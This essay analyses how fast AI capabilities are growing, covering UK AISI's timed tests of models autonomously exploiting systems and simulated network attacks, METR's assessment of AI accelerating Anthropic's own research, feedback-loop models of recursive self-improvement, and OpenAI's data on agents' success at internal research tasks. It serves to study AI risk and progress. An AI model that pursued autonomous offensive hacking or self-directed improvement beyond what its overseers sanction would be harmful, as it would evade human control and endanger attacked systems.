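Part of this rise was catching up, as Naam says. Between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.5 points, while Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry rose by 7.6 points. The other 4.9 points took Anthropic from 4.3 points below the trend to slightly above it, and a company can close that gap only once. Epoch AI's public scores can neither confirm nor rule out the steeper slope that Mowshowitz sees in Anthropic's unreleased models.

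### The UK's cyber tasks

AISI applies METR's method to hacking. In its tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, such as a website or a program whose code it cannot read. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports each model's horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these rules.

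AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time. The November 2025 estimate was 8 months, and the February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether they marked a new pace. In a later comparison with open-weight models, which anyone can download, AISI called the two results some of the largest jumps it had observed since it began testing, but the size of the jumps doesn't show whether the faster pace will continue.

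The revision from 8 months to 4.7 was surprisingly large. If both estimates had covered the period since September 2024, the horizon would have had to grow about 3.6-fold between November and February, doubling about every seven weeks, so AISI probably also changed the period or the set of models. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

An independent study by the research firm Lyptus found a similar change, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizons it measured doubled every 9.8 months counting from 2019, and every 5.7 months counting from 2024. As with METR's estimates, the later start date gives the faster rate.

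The two April models are unlikely to be outliers, because they came from different companies and both beat the trend. But AISI tested both on the same tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. If those six tasks happen to suit AI models, both results are too high.

The token limit, by contrast, makes growth look slower. AISI found that recent models benefit most from a larger allowance, so a fixed limit holds back newer models more than older ones. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

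AISI also runs two simulated attacks on small company networks, which require longer planning. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts. It completed the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. This is evidence that the improvement was real, although two simulations are too few to give a growth rate.

### How long it takes to tell two rates apart

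Two exponential trends that start at the same point separate slowly. With doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months, the faster trend is ahead after t months by a factor of

2^(t/4.7 − t/8)

| Months | Growth at 8 months | Growth at 4.7 months | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 2.1 |
| 24 | 8-fold | 34-fold | 4.3 |

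METR's intervals usually run from half the estimate to double it. If AISI's are similar, one model's result couldn't distinguish the two trends until they differed by a factor of two, which takes 11.4 months. Averaging four models with independent errors of that size would reduce the error to a factor of 1.4, and the trends differ by that much after about six months. But AISI tests the models on the same few long tasks, and averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

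It would take a similar time to answer the question AISI left open, whether the April models began a faster trend or were a one-off step. If they began a trend with a doubling time of three months, it would take about eight months, until December 2026, to pull ahead of the 4.7-month trend by a factor of two. After a one-off step, later models would stay the same factor above the old trend.

More time won't help on the existing tasks, though. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and once a model solves them all, they can't be used to measure whether its successor is twice or ten times as capable. AISI is developing harder tests, including networks with active defences. To compare growth rates with these tests, it would also need to run them on models from before April 2026, because results from only the newest models wouldn't show the earlier growth rate.

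## Anthropic in 2026: research sped up by AI or by spending

Epoch AI's public scores were not enough to tell whether progress at Anthropic had sped up in 2026, partly because they leave out the company's unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, includes them. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. If so, better AI is speeding up AI research, and the future pace of progress depends on how strong this feedback loop is.

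### The feedback loop and its threshold

Let A stand for the level of AI technology. When A doubles, research goes 2^a times as fast, because better AI does more of it. But the easiest improvements are gone by then, so the next doubling takes 2^b times as much research. As long as staff and computing power stay fixed,

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

where c is a constant. Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before, so the shape of the growth depends on the ratio r = a/b. If r is below 1, doublings take longer and longer. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, doubling times shrink. The table assumes that b is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

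| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |

With r at 1.2, A would go to infinity in less than eight years. Like the hyperbola, this can describe a real process only for a while.

Like an epidemic's reproduction number R, the ratio r has a threshold at 1. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1 and grows exponentially when R is above 1, whereas AI technology keeps improving on both sides of its threshold. Its growth slows when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1.

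AI companies keep adding staff and computing power, so AI can grow exponentially even with a weak feedback loop. Imported cases play a similar role in epidemics. When R is 0.5, one imported case leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two cases including the first, or 1/(1 − R). Similarly, if staff and computing power grow at a steady rate and r is below 1, AI technology settles into exponential growth at 1/(1 − r) times the rate it would have without feedback. An r of 0.5 doubles the growth rate and an r of 0.75 quadruples it, but the rate doesn't keep rising in either case.

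### METR's assessment

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had also asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but its own testing then consisted of five tasks, and it had access to the model for ten working days.

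The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index keeps its usual relation to time horizons, the doubling time of task length would have fallen by almost half.

METR's overall judgment also draws on its interviews and the other internal data. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. A speed-up of this size was not the obvious expectation because, as METR explains, diminishing returns and the dependence on more computing power should make progress hard to accelerate unless some other input grows a great deal.

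METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and that estimate is right, Anthropic would be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic credited human work for the leap to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

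In the simple model, going from 1.2 to 2 times the old pace requires an r of only 0.4. Even if the true factor were 3, r would only need to be 0.53. These figures are rough because they assume that AI had no effect on research before October 2025 and that growth has already settled at its new rate. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. A doubled pace is weak support for that, since a loop well below the threshold could produce it.

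Employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

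A 12-fold gain in personal productivity is compatible with a doubled pace of progress. If AI makes 55% of the work on a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes about half as long. Waiting for a training run to finish, for instance, takes the same time however fast a researcher writes code.

METR lists three reasons why it may have overestimated the speed-up:

- It may give too little weight to causes other than AI.
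- The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check.
- Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast.

It also gives three reasons the error could run in the other direction: some growth rates rose again recently, AI is taking over more research tasks, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical effects.

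Using October 2025 as the dividing line also adds some uncertainty. If someone chose it because scores seemed to bend there, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, for the same reason that Epoch AI's search for a break date made a false alarm more likely.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which depended on the removed evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine the evidence.

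In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, and that the information is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent independent researchers from examining the strongest evidence about the cause of the speed-up. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

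### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower figures earlier in the year, and in May METR (2026) had already judged that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small survey of employees, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

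In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that this is relative to the same research done without AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it still considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

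METR reviewed both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally consistent with a central estimate just under 2. But a reader could take it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and those figures have very different implications.

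Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, also gave figures below METR's. Mowshowitz reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 from the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate | Factor | What it describes |
|---|---:|---|
| Public risk report, August | below 2 | research speed with AI, compared with none |
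| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 | one indicator |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 | speed-up |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 | growth of Anthropic's index |
| METR, November | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | growth of Anthropic's index |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3–3) | improvement on well-specified tasks |
| Staff polls, October | about 12 | personal productivity |

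Faster research may not speed up the index's growth by the same factor. If AI doubles the speed of research while further improvements become harder to find, the index will rise less than twice as fast.

The two estimates from the index are directly comparable. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. A change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval, which also contains 1.7. The newer models are more useful for testing rival explanations of the speed-up.

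### Catching up and spending

Naam attributes part of Anthropic's gains to catching up with its competitors. Its public models had caught up by June 2026. A lagging company can improve quickly for a while by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. METR has a closely related worry, that the starting period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 25% faster than its pace before October 2025, the speed-up would be 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

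If Anthropic was growing faster because it was catching up, its growth should have slowed once it reached the frontier. But the three unreleased models came after Anthropic had caught up with the public frontier, and including them raised the growth estimate. Catching up may therefore explain much of the rise up to June, but it is a poor explanation for what followed. However, Anthropic could still have been behind its competitors' unreleased models, and METR's assessment covers only one company.

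Naam objects more broadly that progress on real work inside companies is much slower than benchmarks suggest. He uses almost no data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence is therefore relevant to METR's caveat about easily checked tasks, but it can't show whether Anthropic's progress has sped up.

The effect of spending is harder to separate from the effect of AI. METR found that training compute kept growing and contributed to progress, but its growth did not speed up, so it can't account for a faster pace. This counts against the idea that Anthropic's newer models are better simply because they are larger. Money can also buy more experiments, more researchers and better training data. METR saw figures on staff and computing power but still lists causes other than AI as a possible source of error.

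Running AI agents costs money too. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users do. If a company spends heavily on agents and its research speeds up, AI and spending have both caused the speed-up. Separating the two effects would require knowing how much Anthropic would have achieved by spending the same money on researchers or experiments.

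In METR's experiment with a small language model, agents were cheaper than people only on budgets up to about $3,300. According to The Decoder, METR put the human cost at about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, for each 1% cut in training time, and the project's maintainer found many of the agents' ideas unoriginal. This suggests that in mid-2026 people were still the better investment for harder research. But the test did not include the unreleased models, and the agents worked alone, whereas Anthropic mostly uses AI to assist its researchers.

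The amount of code Anthropic produces also suggests that AI has a large effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that this means each researcher's total output more than doubled, if each line of code is worth as much as before and the code is no more verbose. He warns that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

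The conclusion depends on how important coding is to research. In a standard economic model in which coding makes up a fraction f of research, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^f. Output doubles if f is a third, but is multiplied by only about 1.5 if f is a fifth. AI may also write longer code than people do, which would lower both figures.

The evidence for a real speed-up at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for attributing any exact share of it to AI. METR had the data to rule out one major rival explanation, and catching up does not explain the latest models well. But the 80% figure depends on a judgment about what would have happened without AI, which nobody observed.

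### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A stronger test of the loop is whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding researchers and computing power. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's model requires progress in both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power, and doing the same task better also counts as a gain in efficiency.

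Neither kind can replace the other, because research needs all its tasks done. If AI can do only half of them, the half left to people eventually limits the pace of research, however cheap AI becomes. If AI can do nearly everything but is expensive to run, the available computing power is spread over more tasks, and the total amount of work barely rises.

The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to a team whose output without AI is 1. The rows show how much work AI could supply, as a multiple of the human researchers' work. The columns show the share of tasks that AI can do.

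| AI labour | 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 times | 5.0 | 28 | 31 |
| 300 times | 5.7 | 128 | 298 |

Large gains in output require both a high share of automated tasks and a large amount of AI labour. With half the tasks automated, a hundredfold increase in AI labour less than doubles output. If AI labour stays at three times the human amount, raising automation from 90% to 99% adds nothing.

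Each kind of progress has its own ratio, which works like r, and the loop sustains itself only if both are above 1. For efficiency, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, with both rates measured in logarithms. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio is

ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.07 (using unrounded growth rates)

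Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the pace constant.

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of this growth that an earlier study attributed to better software, and excludes the rest, which the study attributed to more computing power. Based on an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. The resulting ratio is 3.45, far above the threshold.

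To reflect the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---:|
| Both ratios above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which mostly describes past AI development. Tadepalli points out that it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because efficiency had the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws. Nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

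The capability estimate is weakly supported. Tadepalli infers the lengths of research tasks from 96 tasks in METR's suite, which METR did not choose to represent AI research. The estimate also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. As one justification, Tadepalli cites Ord's constant failure rate, which Ord has since given up. But even a third of the estimated capability ratio would be above 1.

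The efficiency ratio has no such margin. Tadepalli measures research input by staff numbers, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. If total research input grew threefold a year instead of 2.4-fold, the ratio would be 0.84, below the threshold of 1. Other published estimates of this kind of ratio range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, so it is unclear whether the ratio is above or below 1.

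Tadepalli compares this method with one from a 2026 paper on AI research by Cunningham and colleagues, who also separated capability from efficiency. They focus on measuring how strongly research responds to each kind of progress, without deriving the response from a detailed model of tasks. Their method needs fewer assumptions, but Tadepalli's can make better use of historical data. METR's *Notes* lists a July 2026 discussion by Whitfill and Cunningham of a paper on whether such feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration sustain itself.

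METR's assessment can't settle this question either. Anthropic was still adding computing power while METR studied it, but an explosion, as Tadepalli defines it, has to continue without added computing power. In the model, growth can also speed up temporarily while one of the two ratios is below 1. A doubled pace in 2026 could be the start of a sustained acceleration or a single rise to a new rate.

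### What could slow progress

Efficiency is hard to measure partly because it improves at different rates in different settings. Tadepalli's main estimate relies on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that fall implies that the computing power needed dropped about 3.2-fold a year. This figure comes from a few openly available models over a short period, so he combines it with three estimates of training efficiency to get 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

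The public contest that METR used for its experiment shows that gains can be much faster on a narrow problem. According to The Decoder, volunteers made 82 changes that cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. That is a 33-fold improvement over about two years, or nearly sixfold a year. But everyone was working on one small model and one target, so the result is weak evidence of how fast large models become cheaper to run.

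Shortages of chips or electricity would slow progress by limiting computing power. A rough estimate based on the 46% software share shows by how much. If software kept improving at the same rate, halving the growth of computing power would lengthen the doubling time of task length from 131 days to about 180, and stopping that growth would lengthen it to about 285. Software would probably slow down as well, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A stronger feedback loop could offset some of the loss. In either case, progress would continue, but more slowly than it has since 2023.

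Money has not been an obvious limit so far. Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. More revenue lets companies buy more computing power, which adds another feedback loop to the one in which AI speeds up research.

Individual companies' growth may not have sped up, even though these figures look superexponential. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. Suppose one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

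The industry's total revenue can't grow faster than that of its fastest-growing company, and even that rate can't last. If an industry with $50 billion in annual revenue grew eightfold a year, it would take in $25.6 trillion a year after three years, close to the annual output of the United States. Revenue growth has to slow within a few years, and growth in computing power will eventually have to slow too unless investors cover the difference or hardware gets cheaper more quickly.

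A change in how companies divide their computing power could slow progress sooner. *METR Time Horizons* based its forecast of a slowdown on the rising share that goes to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning began at 1% of a company's computing power and grew tenfold a year while the total grew threefold, it would use all of it in less than four years, and after that it could grow no faster than the total.

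METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in that conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

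## AI measured on real work

METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic covers well-specified tasks with results that are easy to check. OpenAI and Google have published figures for the tasks their own staff give AI agents at work. Agents do far worse on these tasks than benchmarks suggest, and the writer Ramez Naam concludes from the figures that they are also improving much more slowly.

### How OpenAI counts success

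Most of the data come from two OpenAI reports, both titled *Research acceleration*, dated 6 September and 18 November 2026. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge, from researchers' sessions with coding agents, whether each task succeeded. It groups the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. The last column converts the change in success rate into odds.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Odds multiplied by |
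|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 |

These rates describe tasks that agents completed on their own. Human help makes a large difference on longer work. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Nobody timed a person doing these tasks, so the lengths are rougher than METR's. In September OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a quarter of all tasks were uncertain, a published rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 60%. According to Naam, OpenAI updated its method for the November report.

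Success rates differ more between kinds of work than they changed between March and October. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the categories may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success |
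|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, had already questioned whether AI was about to improve itself explosively. In November he estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published similar data, covering a single period, when it released Gemini Argon.

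He then converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons to estimate what benchmarks imply. The results were 33 times as long for OpenAI, at almost nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, at just over six hours.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The size of that allowance matters a lot at an 80% success rate. Suppose an agent's success on sound requests follows METR's curve, with β equal to 1 and a 50% length of one hour. The next table adds a share of requests that no agent could complete.

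| Hopeless requests | Length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 7.5 minutes |
| 15% | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| 19% | 45 seconds |
| 20% | none |

The agent's ability is the same in every row. Naam writes that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much, but a few percentage points of bad requests can clearly change a gap measured at 80% success.

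The two sets of times may also be based on different workers, which would explain part of the gap. Naam notes that METR's times describe generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster. It's unclear whose speed OpenAI's estimates are based on, but if it's a specialist's, the remaining gaps could be as small as 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold.

Some gap was to be expected. In May 2025 Epoch AI asked why models with a time horizon of about an hour had not automated more work, given that most emails, for example, take less than an hour to write. Paid work is messier than METR's tasks. Lee adds that its goals can change midway and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls it fundamentally flawed to rely on benchmarks to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

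Hanania used Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to argue that graphs like METR's horizons and Epoch's index can mislead. He was answering a critic who had cited both as evidence of rapid exponential growth. The chart is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work today, but even a low level of ability can be growing exponentially. The 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is about five doublings. If the task length on real work doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate for its own tasks, it would reach today's benchmark level in 18 months.

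Naam himself notes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, so his case depends on the growth rate. He reports that OpenAI's 80% length grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

### Three growth rates from the same data

OpenAI's own percentages show fast growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete at lower success rates. In March, agents succeeded 23% of the time on tasks of two to four hours. By October, they succeeded 35% of the time on tasks twice as long, so the task length at which they succeed 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months.

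METR's curve gives rough estimates for other success rates. Each month's success rates on the two groups of tasks are just enough to determine the curve's two parameters, the 50% length and β. The table uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the groups, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Length in March | Length in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
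| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 4.9-fold | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

All three doubling times come from the same four percentages. They differ because the curve became flatter, with β falling from 1.0 to 0.66. The odds of success rose more on longer tasks, so the gains shrink at shorter lengths and almost vanish if the curve is extended down to 15 minutes.

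The 80% row is the least reliable, because it extends a curve based on tasks of two to eight hours down to a quarter of an hour. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 36 minutes, so worse results would have produced a longer horizon. Barry found the same oddity when he altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6. The match with Naam's 16 minutes may be partly luck, since he adjusted his figure upwards. Still, the calculation shows that agents can improve quickly on long tasks while the 80% length hardly changes.

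The choice of growth rate has a huge effect on the forecast. This is how long the 80% length would take to grow 33-fold at each of the rates above:

| Doubling time | Time to grow 33-fold |
|---:|---:|
| 3.6 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 25 months |
| 19 months | almost 8 years |

At the slowest of these rates, the gap would be widening, as Naam says. If METR's horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would grow from 33-fold to more than 200-fold within a year.

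Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar. He is right about work that nobody checks, where even 80% would be too low. But if a researcher can check the work in a minute, a 23% chance of saving five hours may be well worth taking, by the same break-even rule that applies to programmers. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is therefore a reasonable guide to how far people can trust it, but it poorly predicts how much use they can get from it.

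### Why short and long tasks can diverge

Reducing errors per step helps most on long tasks, which give an agent many chances to make a mistake. A 15-minute task may fail because the request left out a necessary fact or a tool broke, which a better model can't always overcome. But if the share of such failures stays fixed, it lowers the 80% length without slowing its growth. In the example with 10% hopeless requests, the 80% length is always an eighth of the 50% length on sound requests, so both double in the same amount of time. Something else must have changed between March and October for the growth rates to differ.

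Part of the change may come from the models. METR's curves have also become flatter, with 80% horizons falling further behind 50% horizons, so the flattening is not limited to work inside OpenAI.

The other likely cause is a change in what people delegate. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Suppose agents do only two kinds of task, and always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve code for running models. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the work to four-tenths, overall success rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The worry is realistic because OpenAI found that monitoring and technical help, which agents do well, both grew notably between January and August.

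Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. For example, agents could improve from 95% to 97% on routine short tasks and from 60% to 70% on awkward ones. If researchers used to delegate four routine tasks for every awkward one and now delegate equal numbers, the overall success rate would still fall from 88% to about 84%. OpenAI also saw researchers delegate higher-level and longer work more often. This would tend to lower the success rate within each group if the new tasks were harder than their length suggests.

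OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing success rates for each kind of work in both months and averaging them with fixed weights. Demographers do this when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. Saving a sample of tasks from March and rerunning them with each new model would be a better check. Until then, we can't tell how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better agents.

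Some evidence counts against a steadily widening gap. METR's 2025 paper found that models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. Those tasks were part of a test suite, so the finding is only indirect evidence about work at OpenAI.

### Research without an answer key

Success rates are harder to define when a project has no agreed right answer. METR's researchers had found none of the models' proposed evaluations useful. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of whole research projects, in which agents received the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars to spend on AI models. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both.

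The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Still, the failures were mostly in judgment, which does not necessarily improve when success rates on bounded tasks rise.

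OpenAI's interviews suggest that people still supply most of the judgment there too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent Codex. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

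### From activity to finished products

Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. According to Infobae, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. That is a doubling about every six weeks, but it includes time spent on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

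OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If output depended only on headcount, a team would accept this trade only if it believed agents made the remaining staff at least 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical. A separate question about computing power had a median answer of 30%.

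OpenAI's models show a smaller change. They have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index, while *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives Epoch AI's estimate for the industry since late 2024 as 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, and the two versions of the index may differ. But most of the growth in agent use came after May, too late to have much effect on an average that starts in August 2025.

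For software developers in general, the gains from AI also shrink between activity and output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and more programs do not create more users.

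The economic model that Kwa applied to Anthropic's code can reconcile a 180% rise in coding activity with a 30% rise in releases if coding is about a quarter of the work of making a release. The 180% figure is the highest estimate, so coding's true share may be larger.

Adoption by firms has grown even more slowly. The share of US firms that report using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept growing by the same factor every eight months, it would double in about 28 months. But the survey counts a firm once whether one employee tries a chatbot or the whole staff works with agents, so it doesn't measure any increase in use at firms that already use AI.

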